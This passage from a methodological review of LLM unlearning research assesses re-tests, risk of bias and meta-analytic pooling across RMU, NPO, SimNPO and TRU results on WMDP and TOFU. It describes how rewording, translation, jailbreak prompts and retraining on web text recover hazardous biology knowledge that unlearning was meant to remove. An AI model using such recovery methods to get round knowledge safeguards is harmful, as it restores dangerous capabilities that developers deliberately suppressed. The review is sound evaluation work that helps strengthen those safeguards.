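| Put the original model through the same test | It does as badly as the unlearned model |

The last control, for re-tests that report damage or find no leak, is to run the same test on the original model. If that model also gave few correct answers to Gupta and colleagues' translated questions, the low leak rate would be weak evidence about whether unlearning worked.

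Song and colleagues combined the first two controls. They retrained unlearned TOFU models on some of the forgotten authors and asked about others. An answer counted as revived if its word overlap had been less than half the original model's score and then reached that level. They gave the retain-only model identical training and calculated

$$\text{excess revival} = r_{\text{unlearned}} - r_{\text{retain-only}},$$

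where $r$ is the share of answers revived. If 30% revive in the unlearned model and 20% in the retain-only model, only the remaining 10 percentage points suggest surviving knowledge. *UNO* (2025) applies the same logic to image generators and finds that the results depend strongly on the dataset.

WMDP has no retain-only model (one trained only on the data to be kept), so researchers who retest unlearning on it have to rely on the other controls. They could also add questions about an invented organism. If the extra training raised accuracy on those too, it would have taught the model something about the test format.

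Song and colleagues also provide the best evidence so far that some unlearning lasts. In one group of GradDiff models, only 2.5% of answers revived and utility was 0.56. In another, 80% revived and utility was 0.44. For RMU, the share of answers that revived ranged from 0% to 70%. The groups differed in their settings, and the researchers had sorted them by a separate measure of how thoroughly the knowledge was removed. A re-test of one GradDiff model therefore can't show whether GradDiff works in general.

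The 0% for RMU was reported without a utility score, so general damage to the models may explain it. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) puts methods that do this kind of damage in a separate category, "globally destructive". Comparisons between methods also need equal starting points. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) points out that a rise in accuracy is hard to interpret when one method started lower than another, so it also compares checkpoints with nearly the same accuracy before retraining.

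### Which claims failed

A re-test can refute a paper's claim, or it can test something more demanding. Xu and colleagues make it easier to tell which has happened by tying each claim that information was removed from a model to the access or attack conditions under which researchers tested it. A score on ordinary questions supports a claim about how the model answers such questions, and the score isn't wrong just because someone can recover the information by retraining the model.

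| Original claim | Re-test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ECO performs best on WMDP | Remove the sentence naming the subject | Its classifier fails |
| RMU largely preserves general knowledge | Change one wrong option | Fails when hazardous terms appear |
| RMU brings WMDP accuracy close to chance | Reword the questions | Holds on the released model |
| NPO passes TOFU's forget quality test | Run it again on another model | Holds |
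| An unlearned model has little hazardous knowledge to reveal | Train it on general web text | Fails for RMU |

Li and colleagues prefer unlearning to refusals because of the last claim, so the web-text result matters even though it does not contradict their accuracy figures. Retraining is a fair test, since the WMDP paper itself included a relearning test, which *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* adopted. Li and colleagues' own results also show that RMU preserved utility unevenly. Accuracy on virology, a harmless MMLU subject, fell from 52.4% to 25.9%.

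For a rough idea of the size of the bias, one can calculate how much of the original above-chance accuracy a re-test recovers:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{accuracy after the re-test} - 25\%}{\text{accuracy before unlearning} - 25\%}$$

For the released RMU model on biology, rewording recovered about 6% and training on web text recovered about 99%. For Llama with LLMU, the twelvefold rise after translation amounts to 27%. The reported RMU score is therefore a nearly unbiased measure of how the model answers when prompted, but it is badly misleading about how much knowledge the model retains.

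### Are re-tests selected for striking failures?

Reported results probably hold up, at least to some extent. Published re-tests may overrepresent failures, because a paper showing that a popular method fails is more interesting than one showing that it works, and re-tests that find no problem may stay unpublished like other null results.

Selection also happens within papers. Doshi and Stickland's main results give the highest accuracy from all their rewordings, and the highest of many scores is partly due to chance. They report that one Llama model withstood every rewording, but their abstract mentions only the tenfold increases in accuracy. Hu, Fu and colleagues likewise mention RMU's resistance on sentence completion only in the discussion and an appendix.

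The re-tests are also less independent of one another than one might assume from their number. Hu, Wu and Smith co-wrote all three papers on edited benchmarks and related training text, and Thaker co-wrote two of them. Three members of Feng's team, including Feng, helped create TOFU, though their paper criticises it too.

None of this matters much for a claim that a particular model kept its knowledge, because one well-controlled recovery is enough to prove it. Feng and colleagues defend their small set of experiments as a "proof of existence". But selected failures can't show how often unlearning fails. To measure that, researchers need to test every model in a defined group and publish all the results.

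Song and colleagues examined the activations of all 398 unlearned models released with OpenUnlearning. In 85% of the models, they found more trace of the forgotten authors than in the retain-only model, though this was true of only 46% of the NPO models. They retrained a sample chosen to cover every method, with the rules for success fixed in advance. They also published a preregistered test that failed. Models with more trace tended to recover more, but the trace did not predict which facts would return (AUC 0.504, almost exactly chance).

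They also trained models to reduce the trace. It fell from 0.67 to 0.55 on their scale, but the share of answers that revived rose from 28% to 39%. This is a reason to keep such audits out of training. If developers start tuning their methods on a popular re-test, passing it will be weaker evidence that the unlearning worked.

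## What happens when adapted criteria are applied to real papers?

In a small test on three papers, adapted risk-of-bias criteria distinguished between unlearning results. One result was rated at high risk of bias, one raised some concerns, and the oldest was only partly assessed. But the grade depends on which result a reviewer picks from a paper and on how the tool treats missing information.

### A draft instrument

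The questions below are an illustrative draft and have not been validated. They cover the domains carried over from the medical and machine learning tools, with implementation and missing runs combined into one domain. For every question, a yes indicates a lower risk of bias.

| Domain | Signalling questions |
|---|---|
| Comparison | Does the paper include strong published alternatives for its claim? Did each method get a similar search for good settings? Did all methods start from the same model? |
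| Implementation and missing runs | Do the baselines follow their published methods or reproduce known scores? Do the averages include every run? |
| Measurement | Can the score show what the paper claims? Does it avoid rewarding a behaviour that only one method was trained to produce? |
| Tuning and data separation | Did the researchers choose settings on data other than the test data? Did they fix the stopping point in advance or choose it on other data? |
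| Selection of the reported result | Does the paper report the benchmark's official scores or explain why not? Did someone else define the main score? Does the claim hold on the paper's other scores? |

The reviewer answers yes, probably yes, probably no, no, or not reported. "Not reported" means that the paper and its appendix lack the information, while "no" means that the researchers did something that could distort the result. Each domain then gets a grade:

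- low risk if every answer is yes or probably yes;
- high risk if an answer is no or probably no and the fault could plausibly reverse the comparison;
- some concerns in all other cases.

The overall grade is the worst domain grade. Missing information can lead to a grade of "some concerns" but not, by itself, "high risk". The draft omits RoB 2's rule that "some concerns" in several domains can add up to "high risk" because, under that rule, papers with short methods sections would get the same grade as papers with serious faults.

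A separate note on applicability covers the model's size, whether the knowledge was real or invented, and what kind of attacker or user the researchers had in mind.

### Three results, one set of questions

The oldest of the three is the WMDP biology result from Li and colleagues, in which RMU's first version had 29.3% accuracy and the best baseline had 45.2%.

The second result comes from *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which compared SimNPO with NPO on the TOFU task that removes 5% of the authors. SimNPO's forget quality was 0.99 and NPO's was 0.79.

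The third is for targeted reasoning unlearning (TRU), which Liao and colleagues introduced in March 2026. A language model judge gave TRU an average of 7.01 out of 10 for "unlearning quality" on WMDP's biology questions, compared with 1.93 for RMU.

The answers are based only on the papers, whereas a full review would also check the released code. "Not assessed" means that the question was not answered for RMU, whether or not its paper reports the relevant information.

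| Question | RMU against its best baseline | SimNPO against NPO | TRU against RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong alternatives? | Probably yes: LLMU, SCRUB and SSD | Yes: NPO is the method it sets out to improve | Probably yes: RMU, NPO and five others |
| Similar search for settings? | Not assessed | Probably yes: a grid search for each | Probably yes: RMU's published settings suit this model |
| Same starting model? | Probably yes: Zephyr-7B | Yes: Llama-2-7B-chat trained on TOFU | Yes: Zephyr-7B |
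| Faithful baselines? | Not assessed | Probably yes: follows the original NPO study | Yes: RMU reproduces its published scores |
| All runs included? | Not assessed | Not reported: a mean of five trials, no word on failures | Not reported: no mention of repeat runs |
| Score can show the claim? | Yes, if the claim is lower accuracy | Probably yes: it measures closeness to the retain-only model | No: it mainly rewards good refusals |
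| Score treats methods alike? | Yes: the same multiple-choice test | Yes: the same statistical test | No: its criteria match TRU's training instructions |
| Settings chosen on other data? | Not assessed | Not reported: search ranges given, selection data not | Probably yes: the main setting came from TOFU |
| Stopping point chosen fairly? | Not assessed | Yes: ten passes for both methods | Not reported: training length missing from the settings |
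| Official scores? | Yes: WMDP and MMLU accuracy | Yes: forget quality and model utility | Yes, in the appendix |
| Main score defined by others? | No: one team built the benchmark and the method | Yes: the TOFU team | No: Liao and colleagues designed it |
| Claim holds on other scores? | Probably yes: MMLU fell by 1.5 points | Probably yes: utility 0.58 against 0.57 | No: RMU wins on all four standard scores |

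These answers produce the following grades:

| Domain | RMU | SimNPO | TRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Ungraded | Low | Low |
| Implementation and missing runs | Ungraded | Some concerns | Some concerns |
| Measurement | Low | Low | High |
| Tuning and data separation | Ungraded | Some concerns | Some concerns |
| Selection of the reported result | Some concerns | Low | High |
| Overall | Ungraded | Some concerns | High |

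### SimNPO: a careful comparison with a small difference

Fan and colleagues argue that NPO, by comparing each answer's probability with the original model's, wastes effort on answers the original model hardly knew. SimNPO drops the original model from the loss and adjusts for the answer's length $|y|$ instead. In its usual form, the loss is

$$L_{\text{SimNPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{\beta/|y|}\right)\right].$$

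They tested the argument by training a model on only half of a forget set and then unlearning both halves. With NPO, forget quality was 0.47 on the half the model had never learned and 0.00 on the half it had learned. With SimNPO, it was 0.70 on both.

The comparison with NPO has an unusual safeguard in that Licong Lin, Ruiqi Zhang and Song Mei co-wrote both papers, so people who knew NPO well took part in running it as a baseline. Both methods used ten training passes and the same learning rate, and each had its other settings tuned by search. The search covered three settings for SimNPO and two for NPO, but SimNPO's extra setting ended up at zero, which switches it off.

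The main uncertainty is about size. Forget quality is a p-value, so 0.99 and 0.79 both mean that the test found no difference from the retain-only model. The p-value can be converted back into the largest gap $D$ between the two models' distributions of truth ratios. The approximation $2\exp(-nD^2)$ is too rough for p-values this high, but it is the first term of a series that works:

$$p \approx 2\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} (-1)^{k-1} \exp\left(-k^2 n D^2\right).$$

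With this task's 200 questions ($n = 200$), a gap of 0.065 gives a forget quality of 0.79, and a gap of 0.045 gives 0.99. The apparently large difference in forget quality therefore corresponds to a difference of two percentage points in the gap, or about four questions. This conversion is approximate because the published scores are averages over five trials. Fan and colleagues don't report the spread across trials, so it's hard to know whether a difference of four questions is more than chance.

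The draft instrument leaves this imprecision out of the grade, but every possible bias matters more when the difference is small. The paper does not state which data guided the search for settings, and it defends setting the extra term to zero with scores from this same forget set. A second reviewer could reasonably argue that correcting for the possible bias might reverse such a narrow win, and grade the domain as high risk.

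The detailed scores show that SimNPO also affected the model's answers about the retained authors. Word overlap on questions about them fell from 0.98 to 0.54, even though model utility fell only from 0.62 to 0.58. NPO did worse, with an overlap of 0.47, so this drop doesn't undermine the comparison between the two methods.

At least one version of the preprint also seems to have a labelling error. The columns for word overlap and answer probability on the forget set are labelled as one minus the score. If those labels were correct, gradient ascent would have left the model reciting every forgotten answer perfectly even though its utility was zero, so the rows for unlearned models probably show the raw scores. Fan and colleagues posted four versions between October 2024 and October 2025, and *Simplicity Prevails* appeared at NeurIPS 2025, so reviewers should record which version they graded.

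### TRU: a score that fits the method

TRU trains a model to reason about whether a question falls within the forbidden subject and, if so, to refuse politely and suggest another topic. DeepSeek's reasoning model wrote the example refusals. The loss adds a small amount of GradDiff to ordinary training on these examples:

$$L_{\text{TRU}} = L_{\text{refusals}} + 0.1\, L_{\text{GradDiff}}.$$

Liao and colleagues had good reason to want a new score. On WMDP, models that GradDiff had ruined tended to choose option A whatever the question, so moving the correct answers to option D raised GradDiff's unlearning score from 76 to a perfect 100 without changing the model.

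Their replacement creates a different problem. The judge scores each answer for relevance (here meaning avoiding the forbidden content), rejection and helpfulness, so an answer does well if it refuses clearly and offers a constructive alternative. TRU's training examples were written under instructions to do almost exactly that. A retain-only model would guess and score badly on rejection and helpfulness, even though it had never learned the material.

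The judge's relevance scores also don't fit their definition. A high score is supposed to indicate strong removal of knowledge, but GradDiff averaged 0.00 on WMDP biology, even though its output in one example is a row of slashes and asterisks, which reveals nothing. The retention scores look odd too, because RMU averaged 6.48 and the untouched model 4.21, which would mean that unlearning made the model much better at answering ordinary questions.

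Liao and colleagues checked whether the choice of judge mattered. On the smallest TOFU task, replacing DeepSeek with a Qwen model lowered TRU's unlearning quality score only from 5.90 to 5.46. This is useful evidence against one judge favouring its own style, but both judges applied the same criteria, so the comparison does not test the criteria themselves.

The paper's introduction says that on WMDP, TRU "significantly outperforms other baselines in both unlearning and retention". Its appendix gives the standard scores, which point the other way against RMU:

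| Standard score | RMU | TRU | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology accuracy | 31.2% | 32.7% | Lower |
| MMLU after biology unlearning | 57.1% | 45.8% | Higher |
| WMDP cybersecurity accuracy | 28.2% | 28.9% | Lower |
| MMLU after cybersecurity unlearning | 57.1% | 44.0% | Higher |

The differences in WMDP accuracy are small, but the difference on MMLU is more than 11 points. On biology, RMU also has the higher retention score from the paper's own judge. The evidence doesn't support a claim that TRU removes more knowledge than RMU, though TRU may still be the better choice for a company that wants its chatbot to refuse gracefully.

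### RMU: a partial assessment

RMU's 29.3% rates as low risk for measurement when treated as a claim about multiple-choice accuracy. Li and colleagues also argue that models that score low on WMDP probably lack the knowledge needed to help with malicious use. In support, they report that neither attacks on the model nor linear probes, which are simple classifiers used to detect knowledge in the activations, recovered that knowledge.

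Later researchers trained the model on general web text and recovered the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. This alone should not change the risk-of-bias grade, which covers how the original study was run. Otherwise, a well-run experiment would become "biased" whenever someone invented a stronger test. A review should report the re-test next to the grade so that readers can see both.

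The same team built the benchmark and the method, which warrants a rating of "some concerns" for selection. The first version of WMDP had 4,157 questions and cost over $200,000 to develop. As a safeguard, at least two experts from different organisations checked each question. Nothing suggests that the team wrote the questions to suit its method, and a 16-point lead would probably remain if the questions changed modestly.

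### Applicability

| | RMU | SimNPO | TRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Zephyr-7B | Llama-2-7B-chat | Zephyr-7B |
| Knowledge | Real, tested through proxy questions | Invented authors | Real, tested through proxy questions |
| Threat considered | Attacks on a model whose weights stay private | Further training on a fifth of the forget set | Translation, jailbreak prompts, brief retraining |

All three models have about seven billion parameters, so none of the results shows what would happen in a much larger commercial model.

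The threat an unlearning method is meant to counter can matter more than the size of the effect. Li and colleagues mainly had in mind a company that keeps its model's weights private. Such a company can let customers fine-tune a model and then apply unlearning before serving it. Recovery through retraining is less alarming there, because the company can run unlearning again. Recovery could be decisive for a developer who publishes the weights, because anyone could retrain the model.

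TRU's robustness tests are also narrower than the list suggests. Retraining on 15 forget-set examples lowered its unlearning quality only from 7.01 to 6.56. This shows that the model kept refusing, but not how many WMDP questions it could now answer.

### Choosing a different result

Other results in these papers would get different grades. On MUSE, Fan and colleagues tuned SimNPO's settings but ran the baselines with the benchmark's settings. They also scored the model after every training pass and kept the best one, without saying whether they did the same for the baselines. NPO can overshoot badly if it trains for too long, so this comparison would deserve a high-risk grade even though the TOFU comparison doesn't.

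TRU's win over NPO is weaker than its comparison with RMU. The baselines used default settings. That was reasonable for RMU, whose published settings came from work on the same Zephyr model. NPO fared much worse, as a comparison with Fan and colleagues shows, because they had searched for settings on Zephyr:

| Method and source | WMDP biology accuracy | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, Fan and colleagues | 32% | 57% |
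| RMU, Liao and colleagues | 31% | 57% |
| NPO, Fan and colleagues | 26% | 44% |
| NPO, Liao and colleagues | 27% | 23% |
| SimNPO, Fan and colleagues | 26% | 48% |
| TRU, Liao and colleagues | 33% | 46% |

The two teams' RMU scores are nearly the same, so their scoring is probably comparable. NPO removed about as much of the target knowledge from both teams' models, but one model still scored 44% on MMLU while the other scored close to chance. Default settings are the most likely explanation for this gap. SimNPO, which Liao and colleagues did not include as a baseline, has better scores than TRU in both columns.

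RMU's defaults may not transfer to other models either. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024) found that most combinations of RMU settings either left a model unaffected or seriously harmed its utility. After searching for settings, it modified the third layer of Llama-3-8B, whereas RMU usually modifies the fifth to seventh layers of Zephyr.

TRU's results on TOFU have a more basic problem. Liao and colleagues measured unlearning quality there on the real-author questions that TOFU uses to test utility. In one example of successful unlearning, the TRU model declines to say which actress Arthur Miller married. TOFU's own utility score would count that refusal as damage. (The paper is also inconsistent about the model, naming Llama-3.1-8B in the set-up and Zephyr-7B above the results.)

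Reviewers should therefore fix their rule for choosing results before anyone starts grading. For most TOFU papers, it would work to choose the official forgetting score on the largest forget set, compared with the best baseline. Choosing the main number in the abstract would be simple, but many abstracts contain no number.

### Would two reviewers agree?

No second reviewer has checked the grades above, and experience with RoB 2 suggests that one would disagree with some of them. Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2020) had four reviewers independently apply RoB 2 to 70 trials, one outcome from each. They measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for chance:

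$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 0 when reviewers agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa for the overall grade was 0.16, which means reviewers agreed only about 45% of the time if they would agree 35% of the time by chance.

That is a poor result for a tool with detailed guidance and experienced users. The same group later found that agreement improved when reviewers worked from written instructions specific to their review. For unlearning, such instructions could list acceptable baselines for each benchmark and define a "similar search" as, for example, one that gives no method more than twice as many trials as another.

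Some of the draft questions should be easy to agree on. Two people reading the same appendix will probably both find that NPO was tuned with a grid search. They are more likely to disagree about whether a fault could plausibly reverse the comparison, and the high-risk grade depends on that judgement. Requiring a written reason would show what they disagree about, but would not remove the disagreement.

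RoB 2 took the reviewers about 28 minutes per result. At that speed, two reviewers each grading one result from each of 300 unlearning papers would need 280 hours in total. Grading all 64 scores in the main MUSE table would take one reviewer about 30 hours. Checking code would add a lot to both figures, since a reviewer may have to run it to find out what a setting does.

### When most answers are "not reported"

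A 2026 review on preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition involving high blood pressure, avoided a full PROBAST+AI assessment because missing information would have dominated the grades. That was sensible if the assessment would have been a long table with "unclear" in nearly every cell. Such a table takes weeks to produce and reflects how authors write up their experiments more than how they run them.

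Unlearning papers may be easier to assess than clinical prediction studies, because many have long appendices and public code. In the worked examples, SimNPO and TRU each have two "not reported" answers out of 12. This sample is too small to predict the rate elsewhere, and both papers include more detail than a short workshop paper would.

Separating missing information from bad practice lets reviewers see which grades could change with more information. A reviewer can email the SimNPO team to ask which data guided the search, and the answer could lower or raise the grade. Further details wouldn't change the TRU result, because the paper already describes the judge's criteria clearly and those criteria are the problem. If the instrument treated every "not reported" as high risk, the two papers would get the same overall grade.

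If reviewers are too lenient about missing information, authors could avoid a high-risk grade by leaving out whatever looks bad. To counter this, a review could print the number of unanswered questions next to the grade, as in "some concerns, two not reported". It could also set a limit, such as four out of 12, beyond which a result gets no grade and readers treat it as unassessable.

### Counting tests instead of grading bias

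Xu and colleagues take a different approach in their survey. Their evidence table records which tests researchers ran. It doesn't grade risk of bias, and they don't claim that independent coders agreed on the entries. The survey's framework has six dimensions:

- efficacy, or how little of the target's influence remains;
- specificity, or how little else changed;
- utility;
- robustness to attempts at recovery;
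- persistence after later updates;
- completeness, or whether the tests covered every place where the information might survive.

The survey also sets out what a successful removal would require. With $V$ for the remaining influence, $Q$ for utility and $D$ for unwanted change, a method passes only if

$$V \le \epsilon, \qquad Q \ge \eta, \qquad D \le \kappa$$

under every required condition and at every required time, where $\epsilon$, $\eta$ and $\kappa$ are limits that researchers set beforehand. (This $\kappa$ has nothing to do with agreement between reviewers.) A failed check rules out a pass, while a missing check leaves the claim unsupported. That is close to the draft instrument's distinction between "no" and "not reported".

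Coders would probably agree more often on whether a team ran a test than on whether a fault could reverse a result, because the first question is more factual. But a list of tests can mislead readers about the tests' value. TRU's experiments cover forgetting, utility, translation, jailbreaks and retraining, so it would look like the best tested of the three methods, even though most of those tests use the judge that rewards refusals. The list and the bias grade give different information, so readers would benefit from seeing them side by side.

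### Would nearly every paper be at high risk?

An overall grade based on the worst domain tends towards high risk as domains are added. Suppose that each of five domains has a 20% chance of a high-risk grade, independently of the others. The chance that a paper gets at least one is

$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 0.67.$$

If each domain had a 30% chance of being rated high risk, 83% of papers would be at high risk overall, close to the 87% that Andaur Navarro and colleagues found with PROBAST. Faults in real papers tend to occur together, which would lower the 83% somewhat. RoB-Route let only three of its domains affect the overall grade and put 38% of comparisons at high risk.

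The figure could be even higher, depending on which claim a reviewer grades. If the claim were "this method removes the knowledge", all three results here would be at high risk, as would nearly every paper that relies on ordinary benchmark scores. Ratings can differ between papers when the reviewer grades the narrower claim that one method beats another on a stated score.

Even if most papers ended up at high risk, the domain grades could still help a reader decide what to use. TRU's high-risk grade applies only to the judge's scores. RMU wins a separate comparison of WMDP and MMLU accuracy in the paper's appendix. Liao and colleagues had no incentive to make RMU look good, so any bias towards their own method would have narrowed RMU's lead. Someone choosing between the two methods could reasonably give that appendix table more weight than the paper's main result.

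## Can the results be pooled?

Pooling most published unlearning results would give a number that looks precise but has no clear meaning. The results often measure different things, seldom come with a usable margin of error, and share so many models and datasets that twenty papers may contain little more evidence than two. Pooling makes more sense within a single study that treats all its models the same way.

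### How a meta-analysis combines results

Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of Cochrane's handbook, describe most methods of meta-analysis as variations on a weighted average. If study $i$ estimates an effect $y_i$ and gets weight $w_i$, the pooled effect is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, y_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

This average needs four things from the studies:

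- a shared estimand, meaning that they all set out to estimate the same quantity;
- an effect size on a comparable scale;
- a variance for each result, which shows how far chance could have moved it;
- independence, so that each result adds new evidence.

The simplest version assumes that every study has the same true effect and weights each one by $1/s_i^2$, where $s_i$ is its standard error. A random-effects analysis lets the true effects differ. Cochrane training slides write the model as

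$$y_i = \mu + u_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $\mu$ is the average true effect, $u_i$ is study $i$'s departure from it, and $\varepsilon_i$ is random error. The departures have variance $\tau^2$, the between-study variance, and the weights become

$$w_i^* = \frac{1}{s_i^2 + \tau^2}.$$

When $\tau^2$ is large the weights are nearly equal, because a very precise study still describes only one of many true effects. The oldest common estimate of $\tau^2$, by DerSimonian and Laird, compares the observed scatter with the scatter that chance would produce. With $w_i = 1/s_i^2$ and $k$ studies,

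$$Q = \sum_i w_i (y_i - \hat\mu)^2, \qquad \tau^2 = \max\left(0,\ \frac{Q - (k-1)}{\sum_i w_i - \sum_i w_i^2 / \sum_i w_i}\right).$$

Reviewers usually report heterogeneity, the real differences between studies' effects, as a percentage:

$$I^2 = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2} \times 100\%,$$

where $s^2$ is a typical study's variance. As a rough guide, Deeks and colleagues say that values up to 40% might not matter and values above 75% indicate considerable heterogeneity, though they warn against relying on fixed thresholds.

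None of these formulas removes bias. Deeks and colleagues point out that the random-effects average is right only if the studies' biases are balanced in both directions, which they consider unlikely. If thirty papers each overstate their own method's performance by about five points, the pooled result will also be about five points too high, and its narrow confidence interval will make it look more trustworthy than any of the individual results.

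### An average that fits neither model

Pooling can mislead even when one team runs all the experiments. For the multimodal benchmark GEMMU, Chew and colleagues used KL Min on two models and tested them with multiple-choice questions about images of the forget-set subjects. Accuracy fell from 74.86% to 47.26% on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a drop of 27.6 percentage points, but only from 88.82% to 88.81% on Qwen3-VL-8B. The mean drop of 13.8 points is far from the result for either model.

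A random-effects analysis would not fix this. The benchmark gives no variances, but if each drop has a standard error of two points, $\tau$ is about 19 points and $I^2$ is 99%. The usual 95% confidence interval for the average drop would then run from −13 to 41 points. The method recommended in Cochrane's software for more than two studies allows for uncertainty in $\tau$, but with two studies it multiplies the standard error by 12.71. This would widen the interval to between −161 and 189 points, although accuracy cannot fall by more than 100 points.

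Pooling results across models is even more misleading when two methods are compared. KL Min lowered accuracy by 24.8 points more than NPO on LLaVA but by 20.2 points less on Qwen. The average difference is 2.3 points, so pooling would make the methods look about equally good at forgetting, although each did much better than the other on one of the models.

Expressing the drops as percentages of the starting score does not solve the problem either. On average across three kinds of image question, KL Min reduced LLaVA's score on the forget set by 45.0% and Qwen's by 2.4%. For GradDiff, the reductions were 92.9% and 93.3%, so an average of 93% would describe both models well. Reviewers therefore have to check heterogeneity for each method and outcome.

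KL Min's results may have differed so much because the models really respond differently, or because the learning-rate search on Qwen was narrower. Deeks and colleagues distinguish real variation in an effect from variation caused by how researchers ran the studies. $I^2$ measures the two together.

### Different goals and incompatible scales

Unlearning papers estimate at least two different quantities. TOFU and MUSE measure closeness to the retain-only model, while WMDP measures suppression of hazardous answers. Suppose a retain-only model scores 33 on some forget-set questions, method A leaves a model scoring 33, and method B leaves one scoring 0. Method A is 33 points better than B if the aim is to match the retain-only model, but 33 points worse if the aim is to suppress answers. Averaging the two comparisons would show no difference between the methods.

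Xu and colleagues distinguish further outcomes, such as deleting a stored record. They conclude that any ranking of methods is limited by differences in where the target came from, what the model had learned and how researchers tested it.

Studies can also differ in how they test whether a model knows a subject. When Chew and colleagues showed Qwen pictures of the forget-set subjects after unlearning with RMU, its multiple-choice accuracy was 2.5%, down from 88.8%. When they named the subject in text instead, accuracy was 83.9%, down from 86.3%. RMU had stopped the model from connecting the pictures to what it knew, but had left most of that knowledge in place. A review that pooled image and text questions would average an almost complete success at unlearning with an almost complete failure.

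Unlearning results may also depend on how the model acquired the knowledge. Chew and colleagues compared real faces and landmarks, which the models knew from their original training, with invented ones added by fine-tuning. Under identical NPO settings, performance on the invented subjects collapsed within the first pass through the data, while performance on the real ones declined much more slowly. The difference was smaller when averaged over eight methods, partly because some methods removed almost no knowledge and others severely damaged the model. This is a reason to analyse TOFU's invented authors and WMDP's real biology separately, even if the two benchmarks shared a common score.

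Finding that common score is difficult. TOFU's forget quality is a p-value, not an effect size. Reviewers in medicine sometimes combine p-values when studies report little else, but this tests only whether there is an effect in at least one study (McKenzie and Brennan, 2024, *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*). Combining forget quality scores would test whether at least one unlearned model differs from its retain-only model, which is of little use to someone choosing a method. The largest gap between the two models' truth-ratio distributions would suit a meta-analysis better.

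When medical studies use different scales, reviewers often divide each study's difference between groups by the standard deviation among patients. Unlearning experiments have no equivalent of patients, and the standard deviation among training runs is a poor substitute. If a method's results barely varied between runs, its effect would appear enormous for that reason alone.

### Repeated runs and missing variances

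Many papers, including those on GEMMU and SimNPO, report no variance. A reviewer could estimate the sampling error from the number of test questions, but this would leave out the variation between training runs.

Papers that do report a variance often report the wrong one. An unlearning experiment has two random stages. Researchers first train a model on all the data, using a training seed, and then unlearn the forget set, using an unlearning seed. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, note that many teams train one model and repeat only the unlearning. With $I$ trained models and $J$ unlearning runs on each, the variance of the average score is

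$$\operatorname{var}(\bar Z) = \frac{1}{I}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{train}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}{J}\right).$$

Increasing $J$ shrinks only the second term. Even with unlimited unlearning runs on one trained model, the full training variance remains, and the researchers can't measure it because all their runs start from that model.

Lanyon and colleagues measured both terms for image classifiers, using 75 training seeds and ten unlearning seeds for each. For a method called UNSIR, the variance of accuracy on the forgotten class averaged 38.6 across training seeds and 22.9 across unlearning seeds, in squared percentage points. Putting these figures into the formula shows how misleading the usual design can be:

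| Trained models | Unlearning runs on each | Actual standard error | Standard error suggested by the runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6.4 points | 1.5 points |
| 1 | 1,000 | 6.2 points | 0.15 points |
| 10 | 1 | 2.5 points | 2.5 points |

Meta-analysis weights depend on the square of the standard error. So under the fixed-effect formula, a study with the first design would get about 18 times the weight it should, and one with the second design would get far more.

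Deterministic methods are the extreme case. SSD, which shrinks the weights that matter most to the forget set, always gives the same result from the same starting model once a fault in its original code is corrected. Repeated runs from one starting model would therefore have a standard error of zero, and the weight $1/s_i^2$ would be infinite. But when the starting models were trained with different seeds, accuracy on the forgotten class after SSD had a standard deviation of about 21 points. Lanyon and colleagues did not retune the corrected version, so tuning might reduce that spread.

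Unlearning seeds sometimes matter more than training seeds. When Lanyon and colleagues removed a narrower category with a method that assigns random labels, the variance was 7.2 across training seeds and 43.4 across unlearning seeds. Researchers can't know in advance which will matter more, so a pilot experiment should vary both.

The evidence for language models is thinner. Lanyon and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU with five seeds and tested removal of 1% of the fictitious authors. With gradient ascent, forget quality and model utility varied across seeds over nearly the full range of possible outcomes. Each trained model had only one unlearning run, so the experiment can't show how much of the spread came from training and how much from unlearning. It does show that a single result can be unrepresentative, and repeating the training was quick, at about ten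 minutes per model.

In experiments on WMDP, nobody can repeat the original training of a model such as Zephyr-7B. Repeating the unlearning is enough to support a claim about Zephyr-7B itself, but a claim about language models in general requires results from other models.

### Twenty papers with the evidence of two

Meta-analysis gains precision by averaging out errors, which works only if the errors are independent. If $k$ equally precise results have a correlation of $\rho$ between their errors, they carry as much information as

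$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent results. Twenty papers with a correlation of 0.5 would be worth 1.9 papers, and even a correlation of 0.2 would reduce them to 4.2.

No one has measured this correlation for unlearning papers, but there are good reasons to expect it to be high. TOFU papers use the same 200 invented authors. Many teams can start from the same released checkpoint, so anything unusual about that training run affects all their results. This makes the training-seed problem worse, because averaging over papers would not remove an error they share.

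Copied baselines have a similar effect. If ten papers copy NPO's score from one earlier table and subtract it from their new methods' scores, any error in that score affects all ten differences. When a paper compares its new method with six baselines, all six differences also depend on the same runs of the new method. McKenzie and Brennan advise including only one outcome or independent comparison from each study in a synthesis. As a related precaution, Xu and colleagues count a preprint and its published version as one contribution in their survey.

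### When pooling is defensible

Khan and colleagues' audit of multimodal unlearning meets more of the conditions for pooling than a collection of papers would, because they used the same scoring rules, methods and definition of success in five settings, each a combination of a model and a benchmark. In each setting, they calculated the correlation between a membership-inference score and $D$, the distance from the retain-only model's accuracy scores. If a lower membership score were a sign of better unlearning, the correlation should have been positive.

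Correlations can't go beyond −1 or 1, so Khan and colleagues transformed each correlation $r$ before averaging:

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}.$$

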